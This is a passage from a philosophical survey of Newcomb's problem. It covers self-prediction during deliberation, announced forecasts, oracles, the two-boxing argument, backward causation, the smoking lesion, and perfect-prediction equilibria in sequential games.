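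Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that gaps like these are ordinary. Suppose Miss Marple was 75% confident at lunch that the butler did it, and is now pacing the garden, thinking over new evidence. Saying that her credence is still 75% would be misleading, but no other figure is right yet. They think deliberation also involves a deeper kind of gap. When people ask themselves whether they believe it is raining, they normally consider the weather, without examining their own minds. Philosophers call this transparency. In the same way, people normally answer the question of what they are about to do by considering what to do. If a guest-house owner asks a guest whether he will have toast, and then whether he expects to order toast, the second question only repeats the first. On this view, people who are deliberating can know what they will do by making up their minds, but cannot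 have a credence about it that they reach by studying themselves as they would study a stranger.

Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, appears to reject Levi's view. He holds that deliberating people are free to believe what they want about their own acts, and that these beliefs are so closely tied to the causes of the acts that they can create evidence strong enough to outweigh earlier correlations. In a companion paper, *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) argue that much of the remaining disagreement is about words, because Joyce calls partly formed intentions "beliefs" and Levi's side does not. Joyce also holds that a chooser may ignore evidence about what they are likely to do, and that "I will probably do it" is never a reason to do it. Levi could accept this, but the credences are still useful in Death in Damascus, where the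 traveller's credence about going to Aleppo is evidence of where Death is.

### Predictions one has reason to trust

In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova says that Hájek's examples, such as choosing a wine, are too easy to show what is right about the crowding-out thesis. She takes a harder one from Berislav Marušić. A woman is considering whether to run a marathon, but has kept only about 30% of her past exercise resolutions. If she believes she will keep this one, she seems to be ignoring her evidence. If she believes she will probably fail, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run.

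Vavova compares the runner with someone who will certainly do the training but has a 30% chance of winning a place in a lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both of them. The runner would still be wrong to think about the two cases in the same way, because keeping up the training is up to her, unlike winning the lottery. Vavova therefore proposes that deliberation complicates prediction. A poor record is still relevant, since it shows that the task is hard and that the runner may need help, but it should not have the same role in her thinking as lottery odds.

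It is unclear what credence this would give her. Vavova suggests that the runner might be more confident of success than the 30% chance warrants, or might treat her record as weaker evidence than the lottery odds. Vavova notes that the first suggestion breaks the usual rule that credences should match known chances. It would also be costly if the runner bet, because the bookmaker's odds are still right for people with her record.

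Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, begins with people who expect to do what they think they should. She distinguishes the question of whether one will do something, which one answers with evidence, from the question of whether to do it, which one answers with reasons for and against. Predicting a decision is not the same as making it. Even if neuroscientists could control someone's thoughts and told her they would make her go for a walk, she would not walk intentionally until she decided to.

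In Hieronymi's main example, a woman is considering whether to adopt a child. Her best friend, who knows her well, is confident that she will. The woman trusts her friend's judgement, so she is confident too, but the decision is complicated and she has not yet made it. She does not yet see the reasons as her friend predicts she will. She can come to see them that way without setting the prediction aside, and doing so only confirms how well her friend knows her. If Hieronymi is right, even the weak thesis is false, because someone can be certain of a decision she still has to make.

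The example depends on a distinction between outcomes that are certain and those that are impervious to one's efforts. Someone may have a genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming fatal, and be unable to do anything about it. That outcome is uncertain but impervious, so it would be unreasonable to try to decide it. The adoption is certain, but it isn't impervious, because it will happen only if she decides on it. Levi would say that she has no choice left to make once not adopting is no longer a serious possibility for her. But if she treated the matter as settled and decided nothing, she would not adopt the child.

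Predictions are more troublesome when people expect to do what they think they should not. Stephen White's *Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a man who says he will gamble away a windfall and insists that he is only predicting this. The man treats his conduct as something to speculate about, though it is his to decide. Hieronymi does not think that all such predictions are evasions. She discusses White's example of Pierre, who expects to betray a friend's secret sooner or later. If he reveals it now to become more popular, he is using his weakness as an excuse. If he reveals it now because he would otherwise do so later, when it would hurt the friend more, he may be making the best of a fault he cannot correct in time.

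### When the Predictor announces the forecast

The woman in Hieronymi's example is not trying to prove her friend wrong. A chooser who is can cause a difficulty of a different kind. Suppose that the Predictor announces a forecast before someone takes one box or two. We can describe the chooser by a function f, which gives the act that follows each announcement. An announcement a is correct only if f(a) = a. Mathematicians call such an a a fixed point of the function. With two acts and two announcements, there are four possible functions:

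| Chooser | Hears "one box" | Hears "two boxes" | Correct announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady one-boxer | takes one | takes one | "one box" |
| Steady two-boxer | takes two | takes two | "two boxes" |
| Compliant | takes one | takes two | either |
| Contrary | takes two | takes one | neither |

The contrary chooser always does the opposite of what the Predictor announces, so no announcement can be correct, however much the Predictor knows. The Predictor may even know the whole bottom row of the table. It can still predict the choice correctly if it keeps the prediction private. For example, it can write "two boxes", seal this in an envelope and announce "one box", and the chooser will take two boxes, as the Predictor wrote. It can also announce nothing and correctly forecast what the chooser will do in that case.

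Askell, in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), considers the thesis that one cannot always predict a free agent who does not choose at random, even with full information about the agent and their situation. A contrary chooser, who does the opposite of what is predicted, supports this thesis only if they learn the prediction, which then becomes part of their situation. Even then, an announced probability may be correct if the chooser randomizes. For example, if someone who hears that they have a probability x of taking one box does so with probability 1 − x, an announcement of 50% is correct. The same idea applies to groups, where an outcome may have to be one that would still occur if all the players foresaw it.

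Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, argued in 1960 that even a complete science of the brain would leave a person's choice open from that person's own point of view. Believing a prediction would change the brain it describes and might make the prediction false. Scientists could perhaps allow for this and find a prediction that would be true if the person believed it. But it might be true only if the person believed it, in which case the person would make no mistake by disbelieving it. The compliant chooser illustrates this, because each announcement comes true if the Predictor makes it, and neither choice is inevitable beforehand. MacKay's argument concerns what the chooser has to accept, so an observer who doesn't tell the chooser the prediction can still be right.

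The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in 1965 that secrecy might not protect the prediction. If contrary choosers have the Predictor's data and an equally good computer, they can work out the forecast and do the opposite. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that this assumes both sides have time to finish their calculations, when the chooser must work out what the Predictor will forecast and the Predictor must work out what the chooser will do after that. Lloyd's theorem about deciders rests on the same kind of obstacle, and there too a Predictor with a faster machine can overcome it.

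### Both boxes transparent

In one variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, so seeing what is in the large box amounts to being told the prediction. If it holds $1,000,000, the Predictor expects the chooser to take only that box, and if it is empty, the Predictor expects the chooser to take both. A Predictor that makes no mistakes will fill the large box for someone who would take only that box whatever it contained, and leave it empty for someone who would take both regardless. It can do either for someone who always does what was predicted. No Predictor can be right about someone who always does the opposite. That person takes both boxes on seeing the million and leaves with $1,001,000, or takes only the empty box and leaves with nothing.

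We therefore cannot assume that the Predictor is accurate about everyone who might face this problem. We could exclude contrary choosers, or we could change what the Predictor forecasts, so that it puts the million in the large box if and only if it forecasts that the chooser would take only that box on seeing it full. It can forecast this correctly for every row of the table. The steady two-boxer and the contrary chooser will both find the large box empty. The contrary chooser will then take it alone, but this does not contradict the forecast, which was about what they would do if the box were full.

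Evidential and causal decision theory both recommend taking both boxes once the chooser can see the million, as long as the Predictor can make mistakes. The chooser is equally confident that the money is there whichever act they suppose they will perform, and taking both boxes brings $1,000 more. A good Predictor foresees that someone who follows either theory at that moment will take both, so it will seldom show them the million.

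### Foreknowledge

Gallow (2021), in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, considers an oracle who perceives future events much as other people perceive present ones, so the events themselves cause the oracle's reports. Gallow assumes only that someone could rationally take the possibility of such oracles seriously. Lewis thought such cases were a much bigger problem for decision theory than Newcomb's problem, but Gallow argues that they create no new problem for CDT.

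In one case, someone can pay $50 for a ticket that pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads, and an oracle has told them that it will land tails. If they use the coin's 50% chance of heads to work out what would happen if they bought the ticket, their expected gain is 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50, or $25, so they buy a ticket that they know will lose. Some philosophers respond that a reliable prophecy must change the chance of heads. Gallow thinks the mistake is in how they imagine buying the ticket. Buying it doesn't affect the coin, so they should hold the result fixed, whatever its chance was. The ticket is then worth −$50, and a follower of CDT refuses it.

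It would be wrong to hold every foretold event fixed in this way. A poor soldier can spend her life savings on armour before a battle. Her chance of surviving is 90% with it and 10% without it, and the oracle tells her that she will survive. It may seem that she should keep her money. But her survival is certain without being impervious, in Hieronymi's terms, because the armour may be what saves her. Gallow makes survival worth 100 and the savings worth 10. If c is her credence that she will buy the armour, the causal values are:

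Buy: 100c + 90(1 − c) = 90 + 10c

Do not buy: 20c + 110(1 − c) = 110 − 90c

The 20 is what going without the armour would be worth if she is in fact going to buy it and owes her survival to it: 0.1 × 110 + 0.9 × 10. Buying is better if c is above 1/5, and worse if c is below. A follower of CDT therefore needs the credence that the strong thesis prohibits, and the choice CDT recommends depends on what she already expects to do. Gallow regards this dependence as a fault in CDT and thinks she should buy the armour whatever her credence. But the same fault appears in Death in Damascus, where the prediction is of the usual kind, so foreknowledge does not cause it.

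The oracle can also predict the choice itself. Suppose that someone can take either $1 or $100, and the oracle says that they will take the $1. Gallow thinks that they should still take the $100. As they start to lean towards the $100, they gain evidence that the prediction was false or that they have misremembered it, so they should not take the prediction for granted while deliberating. If they take the $1 anyway, they have knowingly chosen irrationally, as weak-willed people often do. If someone would take the $100 whatever the oracle said, the oracle can be right only by predicting the $100, so a reliable oracle would be unlikely to predict the $1.

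Gallow's advice also applies to the transparent boxes, although the Predictor who makes the forecast there cannot see the future. The million is evidence that the chooser will take one box. If they start leaning towards taking both, they should begin to doubt the forecast, but they have no reason to doubt that the money is there.

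## Whether a choice can bear on a prediction already made

Someone who can see a million dollars through a transparent lid has no reason to think it will vanish if they take both boxes. Two-boxers think the same is true when the lid is opaque. Nozick illustrated this with an onlooker behind the boxes who can see into the opaque one but may not speak. The chooser knows that the onlooker would advise taking both boxes, whether or not the money is there.

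### The argument for two boxes

Written out in full, the two-boxer's argument has five premises:

1. The opaque box already contains either $1,000,000 or nothing.
2. Nothing the chooser does now has any effect on which it contains.
3. If it contains $1,000,000, the chooser would get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one.
4. If it contains nothing, the chooser would get $1,000 by taking both boxes and nothing by taking one.
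5. If one act would bring more than another in every state, and the chooser cannot affect which state obtains, it is irrational to choose the other.

The chooser should therefore take both boxes. Premise 5 applies only to states the chooser cannot affect, so it does not justify a student's decision not to study for an exam.

Hardly anyone rejects premise 1. On Niels Bohr's interpretation of quantum mechanics, some facts are not settled until somebody makes a measurement, so a chooser might hope that the contents of the box are still open. Nozick's answer in *Scientific American* (1974) was to ask what the chooser would do knowing that other people could already see inside. (A chooser who might be a simulation in the Predictor's computer has a different reason to doubt premise 1, which comes up later.)

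People who think the choice influences the forecast reject premise 2. People who think the box would have had different contents if the choice had been different reject premises 3 and 4. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, can accept the first four premises. He rejects premise 5 because the contents of the box are not probabilistically independent of the choice.

Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, also reject premise 5, although they would take both boxes. In their counterexample, an agent can press a white or a black button with either hand. A predictor has put $100 in the box connected to the button it expects her not to press, and nothing in the other box. She gets an extra $5 for using her right hand. The predictor predicts 90% of right-handed presses correctly, but only half of left-handed ones. Whatever the boxes contain, pressing either button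 with her right hand would get her $5 more than pressing the same button with her left. But people who use their right hands average $15, and those who use their left average $50. Spencer and Wells think she should use her left.

They defend two-boxing with the narrower principle that a chooser should take an act if she can know it would bring the most and would still know this after deciding on it. In Newcomb's problem, she can know this about taking both boxes, and deciding to take both does not make her doubt it. In the button case, however, once she decides to press white with her right hand, she expects the $100 to be in the black box. This repair gives up premise 5 as a general rule but still depends on premises 2, 3 and 4. Whether those are true depends on how the choice and the forecast are connected.

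### What connects the choice with the forecast

The simplest explanation of an accurate forecast is that the forecast and the choice have a common cause. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, ancestry, diet and whether they have read *Peer Gynt* or *The Divine Comedy*. Some of these differences affect how people think about the boxes, and others are only correlated with the ones that do. A Predictor who can see only library records or bowling scores might still be right 80% of the time. A resident who reaches for both boxes expects the opaque box to be empty, because they are probably the kind of person for whom the Predictor left it empty. But reaching for both boxes did not make them that kind of person. If the common cause is the only connection between the forecast and the choice, premises 2, 3 and 4 are all true.

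A one-boxer can accept this history and still reject premises 3 and 4, which are about what would happen if the chooser did something she may not in fact do. Philosophers often evaluate such statements, called counterfactuals, by considering the closest possible world, which is the world most like ours in which she does it. *Contingent Free Choice* (2019) describes the disagreement in these terms. According to the one-boxer, the closest world in which she takes both boxes is one where the Predictor foresaw this and left the box empty. According to the two-boxer, the box has the same contents in the closest world as in ours, and the Predictor is wrong there. Lewis called a counterfactual like the one-boxer's "backtracking", because it is about what would have happened earlier if a later event had been different.

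The one-boxer's world differs from ours in its past, and the two-boxer's differs in containing a mistake by a Predictor who rarely makes any. The choice between these worlds matters even to people who agree on the formula for causal decision theory. In 1978, Gibbard and Harper proposed calculating expected utility from the probabilities of counterfactuals, which led them to recommend two-boxing. *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009) points out that this result depends on how one interprets the counterfactuals. Terence Horgan argued in 1981 that if the counterfactuals backtrack, the calculation favours taking one box.

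*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) makes a similar objection to the argument from dominance. If we hold the contents of the box fixed, switching from one box to two brings another $1,000. If we instead hold fixed that the forecast nearly always matches the act, the same switch makes the chooser poorer. Functional decision theory holds the match fixed because the chooser and the Predictor depend on the same computation. On this view, each decision theory has its own notion of dominance, so dominance cannot decide between them. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) concludes that one-boxers and two-boxers are both rational but make opposite assumptions. This describes the disagreement well, but someone facing the boxes still has to decide which assumption to act on.

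Jan Hendrik Schmidt rejected premise 2. In his story in *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation* (1998), a philosopher wakes up on his birthday to find two boxes on the kitchen table. One contains a cheque for £1,000, and the other contains a cheque too small for any human instrument to detect, made out for either £1,000,000 or nothing. The senders are dwarfs made of particles far smaller than those that make up humans. The world is deterministic, and the dwarfs can measure the particles in a human body precisely enough to predict everything it will do for the next 24 hours. They wrote the tiny cheque almost a day before the philosopher read their note. He has one minute to decide whether to leave the £1,000. Thousands of other people have played, and only those who left the £1,000 received the million.

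Schmidt argues that anyone in this position would naturally believe they could influence what the dwarfs had written. If you would leave the £1,000 *in order that* the million should have been on the cheque, you believe in backward causation in a simple, practical sense. He does not deny that nothing here works backwards in other senses of "cause", and Neal thinks the ordinary sense is one of these. Physically, the cheque and the choice again have a common cause, the state of the philosopher's body and surroundings the day before. Neal also notes that if the one-minute limit were essential, the paper would refute itself, because it took much longer than a minute to write. *Backward Causation, Isolation and the Pursuit of Justice* questions whether human actions would be so predictable even in a Newtonian world. It also imagines a trial for a murder committed by this kind of backward causation,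 in which a skilful lawyer uses the same model to make the jury's deliberations look absurd.

Michael Dummett had already argued that it can make sense to do something now so that an earlier event will have happened. In a 1954 paper, he imagined finding that whenever he said "Click!" before opening an envelope, the envelope did not contain a bill. If this went on for months and he could find no ordinary explanation, he argued, it would be rational to keep saying "Click!". He called the connection "quasi-causation". By 1964 he was willing to call such connections backward causation. His example that year was a chief who dances for six days so that the young men of the tribe will be brave on a lion hunt, although the hunt ends after the fourth day.

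Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, turn the envelope case into a Newcomb problem by charging Dummett twopence for each "Click!". Whatever is in the envelope, he saves twopence by keeping quiet, but people who pay will have fewer bills. Price and Liu use the case to pose a dilemma for causal decision theorists. If these theorists identify causes by a test that does not mention rational choice, such as whether they come no later than their effects, they have to explain why that test should govern what people do about their bills. If they count something as a cause whenever it makes sense to do it for the sake of the result, they have to know whether saying "Click!" makes sense before they can call it a cause, so they cannot use causal decision theory to find out.

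Price defends the second option. In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (Price, 2011), he compares causation with chance. Lewis held that people should call a feature of the world "chance" only if knowing about it could properly guide their credences, and Price proposes a similar tie between causation and choice.

The dilemma is most troublesome when, as Dummett required, nobody can find an ordinary explanation for the pattern. Neal's town and Schmidt's dwarfs both have an ordinary explanation. In the town, a causal theorist can justify letting forward causation guide the choice, rather than simply insist on it, because among people with the same background and the same bowling scores, those who take both boxes find the million just as often as those who take one.

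Spohn argues that the decision comes before the prediction. On his view, someone who first thinks about the boxes after the Predictor has filled them only discovers a view they already held. The Predictor responded to that view, so the decision caused the million to be put in the box, as an earlier event causes a later one, and causal decision theory recommends taking one box. Neal objects that people can reconsider a long-held view and reach a different conclusion. Spohn could reply that a good Predictor foresees the reconsideration too, but this would show only that the causes of the decision were in place, not that the decision had been made. In Hieronymi's example, a friend can tell that a woman will decide to adopt a child, but that doesn't mean the woman has already decided.

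A follower of causal decision theory could take one box without being convinced by any of this. Suppose they have credence c that the forecast depends on the choice in a way the theory should count, so that the Predictor would have foreseen either act. One-boxing is $999,000 better if the forecast does depend on the choice in this way and $1,000 worse if it doesn't, so it has the higher expected value whenever c is above 0.001. Statements of the problem usually rule out this uncertainty by making the chooser certain of the causal facts, but a causal theorist with even slight doubts about the metaphysics may not be certain enough.

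### The smoking lesion

Philosophers often test these views on the smoking lesion, a medical case like Nozick's example of the academic gene. Susan would enjoy smoking. In her world, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Nearly everyone, including Ahmed, thinks she should smoke.

Suppose Susan assigns smoking a value of 10 and cancer a value of −1,000, and that 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers get cancer. A simple evidential calculation gives smoking a value of −790 and abstaining a value of −200, so it seems to recommend abstaining. Evidential theorists usually answer with the "tickle defence". The lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, and Susan already knows whether she wants to. Once she takes this desire into account, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so she may as well smoke. Neal suspects this is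 "too clever", and that people reach the right answer by thinking about causes.

Neal also describes a version that the defence does not cover. Everybody wants to smoke and knows that smoking is harmless, but people with the lesion tend to reason as causal theorists do, and people without it as evidential theorists do. Susan then has no telltale desire to notice, and she gets the bad news only by deciding. Ahmed considers such a lesion absurd, because a lesion that makes people smoke should do so whether or not they have heard that smoking is a bad sign. Neal replies that we can imagine a world where everybody has heard. Ellery Eells had objected that rational people all use the same decision rule, so a lesion could not affect which rule they use. But philosophers have disagreed for decades about which rule is rational, and at least one side must be mistaken. Neal would still smoke. He doubts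 that anyone would try to protect themselves from cancer by reasoning badly, even if people who reasoned well got it more often.

Price and Liu explain differently why Susan should smoke in the usual version. People who give up smoking to lower their risk of cancer have the lesion just as often as those who carry on, so giving up for this reason doesn't help them. They contrast this with Newcomb's problem, where people who take one box for evidential reasons get rich. But in Neal's version, people who abstain for evidential reasons get cancer less often. By Price and Liu's test, abstaining would then be a sensible way to avoid cancer, and we would have to say that people can influence a lesion they already had when they began to think about smoking.

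Backtracking counterfactuals lead to the same difficulty. If "had she taken both boxes, the box would have been empty" is a good reason to take only one, it is hard to see why "had she not smoked, she would not have had the lesion" is a bad reason to abstain. A one-boxer who wants to smoke therefore needs a difference between the cases. Spohn's early decision provides one, because a Predictor responds to the chooser's settled view, whereas the lesion causes it. A shared computation would provide another, because a lesion does not compute what Susan will do.

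### When the forecast is about everyone else

In Neal's impersonal Newcomb problem, the Predictor treats all choosers alike and examines none of them. It has learned from a sample what most people in the population do, and it fills everybody's box if the majority take one box and nobody's if the majority take two. Choosers know only that the proportion of one-boxers is either R or 1 − R.

A chooser who regards the two possibilities as equally likely, and thinks of themselves as typical, can calculate the probability that the million is there if they take one box:

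0.5R / (0.5R + 0.5(1 − R)) = R

By the same reasoning, if they take both boxes, the probability that the box is empty is also R. The evidential values are therefore the same as in the standard problem. If R is 0.8, one-boxing is worth $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000.

However, everyone in the population has the same amount in their opaque box, so the two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. Suppose 1,000 people choose in each of two cities, and 800 take one box in the first and 200 in the second. In the first city, one-boxers get $1,000,000 and two-boxers $1,001,000. In the second, one-boxers get nothing and two-boxers $1,000. If we combine the cities, the average is $800,000 for one-boxers and $201,000 for two-boxers, which matches the evidential calculation. One-boxers do better overall only because most of them live in the city with full boxes.

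In this case, the choice and the prediction seem to be linked only by a common cause. The Predictor never learned the chooser's settled view, so it makes no difference whether the chooser decided early. If one resident of Toronto had chosen differently, the rest of Toronto would surely have chosen as before. Neal admits that the common causes might be almost anything, including the climate, shared genes or a book that many residents have bought. But he argues that the chooser does not need to identify them, because two-boxing is better whatever they are.

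Neal uses this case to connect the lesion problem to the standard problem. A Predictor who sorts people into categories in effect runs a separate impersonal problem for each category. Neal suggests that people who would smoke in Susan's position but take one box in this one are influenced by what Shafir and Tversky called "quasi-magical" thinking. In their experiments, people often cooperated when they did not know the other player's move, although they would have defected if they had known it, whichever move it was.

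### Paying to learn the cause

The philosopher John Pollock tried to show that uncertainty about the cause should not matter. In his 2010 thought experiment, the Predictor relies on a gene with two variants, one common among one-boxers and the other among two-boxers. The chooser can take a test that reveals their variant, and so what is in the box. Pollock thinks everyone would agree to take both boxes after either result. He concludes that the chooser should take both without the test, and that paying $500 for the test would be foolish. Neal agrees, provided that the chooser is offered the test by rare luck and after the forecast. If many people could take the test, it would change the behaviour that the forecasts rely on.

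Whether evidential decision theory recommends paying depends on the chooser's credence q that the million is there. Suppose that accepting the offer is not itself evidence about the gene. Someone who pays will take both boxes afterwards, so the two options are worth:

Pay, then take both boxes: q × 1,000,000 + 1,000 − 500

Do not pay, and take one box: R × 1,000,000

Someone who is already sure that they will take one box has a q equal to R, so paying for the test is $500 better. They would be buying information that leads to the same choice whatever it is, which Neal calls "clearly irrational". Someone with a q of 0.5, facing a Predictor that is 90% accurate, expects $500,500 if they pay and $900,000 if they don't. They should refuse the test even if it is free, which is no less strange.

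Ahmed replies that the chooser faces a different decision problem after the test. Taking one box is evidence that the million is there before the test, but afterwards the chooser already has the evidence and the choice adds none. He therefore sees nothing wrong in planning to take one box without the information and both boxes with it. He says that insisting the change in evidence matters in practice only if the chooser's knowledge about causes also changes would assume that evidential decision theory is false.

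Ahmed is right that Pollock's argument is not independent of the dispute. The step from "I would take both after either result" to "I should take both now" is premise 5 applied to the results of the test. Still, the example makes rejecting premise 5 look worse, because the evidential theorist must either pay to learn something that cannot affect their final choice or turn down a free chance to learn it. Neal suggests that one-boxers resist the conclusion because a single gene is an unrealistic cause. The real causes would be numerous and obscure, and it is harder to imagine going through them one by one and finding two boxes better in every case.

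### "Why aren't you rich?"

One-boxers have a simpler argument, which Gibbard and Harper discussed in 1978 under the name "Why ain'cha rich?". Most people who take one box leave with a million dollars, while most who take both leave with a thousand. Oesterheld and Conitzer write that causal decision theorists, who take both, "walk away with less money". If taking both boxes is the rational choice, it is odd that it so reliably leaves people with less.

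Causal theorists reply that the two groups had different opportunities. Spencer and Wells describe one-boxers as nearly always choosing in "lucrative rooms", which contain more than a million dollars, and two-boxers as nearly always choosing in rooms that contain a thousand. Someone who chooses foolishly in a lucrative room can still get more than someone who chooses wisely in a poor one. This reply does not defend a rule that leaves people poorer when their opportunities are the same. In the case of the two buttons, every room contains exactly $105, so people who use their right hands do worse only because of their choices.

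The reply is convincing when the Predictor uses categories. In Neal's example with two groups, the Predictor always forecasts one-boxing for the smaller group, and does so for a random 13.9% of the larger group. The average winnings are then:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Smaller group | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | $770,000 | $231,000 |

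Two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers in both groups, and one-boxers do better overall because most of them are in the smaller group. The wealth of one-boxers is therefore no reason for anyone in either group to take one box.

Price and Liu think that causal theorists are not entitled to the other half of their reply, that a one-boxer who left with a million would have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. One-boxers can deny this, as Dummett did in 1986. In his version, a psychologist puts either £10 or £1,000 in each of two boxes. Smith opens both, gets £20, and says he would have got only £10 by opening one. Jones replies that if Smith had opened only one, the psychologist would have put £1,000 in each. Dummett thought that Smith's claim fitted ordinary usage better, but that this did not affect what it was rational to do. Price and Liu think he conceded too much, since the counterfactual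 is as disputed as the choice. But if the Predictor sorts people into categories, Jones's reply implies that Smith would have been in a different category if he had opened one box, and there is little reason to believe that.

The table helps two-boxers less as the Predictor becomes more accurate. The comparison requires people with the same background and the same forecast who choose differently. If the Predictor follows each person's reasoning so closely that there are hardly any such people, two-boxers can no longer point to a group in which they do better, and they have to rely on premises 3 and 4 alone.

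### A Predictor that is never wrong

Neither the evidential nor the causal calculation changes abruptly when the predictor's accuracy, R, reaches exactly 1. The evidential values of taking one box and taking two are $999,900 and $1,100 when R is 0.9999, and $1,000,000 and $1,000 when R is 1. The causal value of taking two boxes is $1,000 higher than that of taking one in both cases. Some people who would otherwise take both boxes still think perfect accuracy is a decisive reason to take one, because the only outcomes left are $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for two.

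It matters whether the Predictor merely never makes a mistake or could not make one. Suppose first that it has never been wrong and never will be, but could have been. All five premises can then still be true, because the Predictor's perfect record covers only the choices people actually make. A two-boxer can still say that someone who took one box would have got $1,001,000 by taking both, since the Predictor would then have made its only mistake.

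Suppose that a mistaken prediction is impossible, so that there is no possible world in which someone takes both boxes and finds the million. Premise 3 then describes something that could not happen. Spencer and Wells define dominance in terms of states that are compatible with every act, and the contents of the box no longer meet this condition, so the argument for taking both boxes cannot be made. *Contingent Free Choice* uses the corresponding counterfactual, that if the chooser had taken both boxes, the Predictor would have predicted it.

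Schmidt's dwarfs fall between these cases. They are infallible because the laws of physics and the state of the world the day before allow only one choice. We can imagine the philosopher choosing differently in two ways. If the earlier state had been different, the dwarfs would have measured that state and written a different cheque. If the past had been the same but the laws had failed for an instant as he chose, the cheque would have been the same and the dwarfs would have been wrong. Physical infallibility therefore does not determine whether the counterfactual backtracks.

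According to Wolpert and Benford, Nozick avoided the case of a perfect Predictor to exclude backward causation. Neal does not consider a perfect Predictor because he does not see how one could exist or how a chooser could be certain of facing one. Even a long record of correct forecasts would not be enough, because it shows only that the Predictor has been right about what people did, and the two-boxer's premises are about what would have happened if they had done something else.

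## Games in which earlier players foresee later moves

In ordinary dealings, people who foresee a choice usually have an interest in it, unlike the Predictor in Newcomb's problem, who has nothing to gain or lose from what the chooser does. A lender makes a loan only after judging whether the borrower will repay, and a baker who hands over a loaf before being paid relies on a prediction about the customer. In *Temps et rationalité*, Jean-Pierre Dupuy (1994) argued that a well-known puzzle about such games is a Newcomb problem, and that exchange can be rational even when one party's promise is not credible.

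### Occurring time and projected time

Dupuy distinguishes two conceptions of time. In occurring time, the past is fixed while one chooses, and the future branches like a decision tree. The chooser looks only at the branches ahead, and the ones not taken remain things that could have happened. In projected time, the chooser assumes that people in the past anticipated the choice. If the chooser had chosen differently, those people would have expected that instead and might have acted differently. Past and future form a loop, in which people's expectations help to produce the events they correctly expect.

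*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, which Dupuy wrote with Ghislain Fourny and Stéphane Reiche, compares choosing in projected time with two economic models of competition between firms. In Cournot's model, each firm takes the other's output as given. In Stackelberg's, the leading firm chooses its output knowing how the other will react. Someone choosing in projected time also takes into account how earlier players react, but those players react to what they expect rather than what they have seen. This reasoning uses backtracking counterfactuals, so it needs no signal from the future.

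A forecast in projected time has to be a fixed point, meaning that people still make it true after taking it into account. Dupuy, in *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, gives the example of French economic planning under Pierre Massé, in which planners looked for a future that people would want and would find credible enough to bring about. Disasters are harder to forecast this way, because people who believe a forecast of an avoidable disaster will prevent it, much as a contrary chooser falsifies every announcement. Projected time has no unrealized possibilities, so the forecast cannot be defended in the usual way, as a description of what would have happened without the warning. Dupuy suggests including in the forecast a small probability ε that the warning fails. He thinks the warning works with probability 1 − ε because of this possible failure, and would not work if ε were zero.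 The essay only sketches his reasoning.

### Trusting a customer

The assurance game makes the idea more precise. Peter can stop, which leaves both players with 0, or trust Mary, who then chooses. In *Contingent Free Choice*, Peter is a baker who may hand over a loaf, and Mary is a customer who may then pay for it.

| | Peter gets | Mary gets |
|---|---|---|
| Peter stops | 0 | 0 |
| Peter trusts Mary and she pays | 1 | 1 |
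| Peter trusts Mary and she does not pay | −1 | 2 |

Game theorists usually solve such games by backward induction, which starts with the last choice and works towards the first. Mary prefers 2 to 1, so she would not pay. Peter predicts this and prefers 0 to −1, so he stops at once, although both would have preferred the exchange. If Mary ever got to choose, she would treat Peter's move as settled.

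The Perfect Prediction Equilibrium of Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy is a solution for players who think in projected time. It applies to games with a finite tree and no chance moves, in which players know all the earlier moves when they choose (perfect information) and no player is indifferent between two outcomes. The players are rational, and this is common knowledge, meaning that they all know it, know that the others know it, and so on. These assumptions are mostly standard. The solution adds the assumption that the outcome and the reasoning that leads to it are also common knowledge from the start, and that the players would have foreseen any other outcome just as well.

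We then look for an outcome that nobody would have prevented after foreseeing it. Starting at the first move, we apply two principles:

1. Preemption: at a point the game reaches, eliminate an outcome if the player there has a different move whose remaining outcomes are all better for that player. Anyone who foresaw the outcome would have made the other move, so nobody can correctly foresee it.
2. Rational choice: if all the remaining outcomes of one move are better for the player than all those of the other moves, the player makes that move.

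In the assurance game, Peter would not trust Mary if he foresaw the outcome (−1, 2), in which she doesn't pay, because he could get 0 by stopping. Preemption therefore eliminates that outcome. The only remaining outcome in which he trusts her is (1, 1), so by the second principle Peter trusts her, and Mary then pays.

### Leaving the money on the table

In the take-or-leave game, a referee puts dollars on a table one at a time. Peter and Mary take turns to either take the pot, which ends the game, or leave it to grow. Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy let the loser's payoff grow as well, so that there are no ties. With five dollars, the payoffs could be:

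| | Peter gets | Mary gets |
|---|---|---|
| Peter takes at $1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mary takes at $2 | 0 | 2 |
| Peter takes at $3 | 3 | 1 |
| Mary takes at $4 | 2 | 4 |
| Peter takes at $5 | 5 | 3 |

By backward induction, Mary would take the pot at $4, since she would get only $3 by waiting. Peter would therefore take it at $3, Mary at $2, and Peter at $1. The game ends immediately, with $1 for Peter and nothing for Mary.

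Under perfect prediction, Peter would take the first dollar if he foresaw Mary taking the pot at $2, which eliminates that outcome. Every other outcome of leaving the dollar gives him more than 1, so he leaves it, and Mary has to leave the pot too. At $3, Peter would take the pot if he foresaw Mary taking it at $4. This eliminates her only other chance to take it, and the game continues to (5, 3). Mary never preempts anything, because each time she moves, Peter's foresight has already ruled out her taking the pot.

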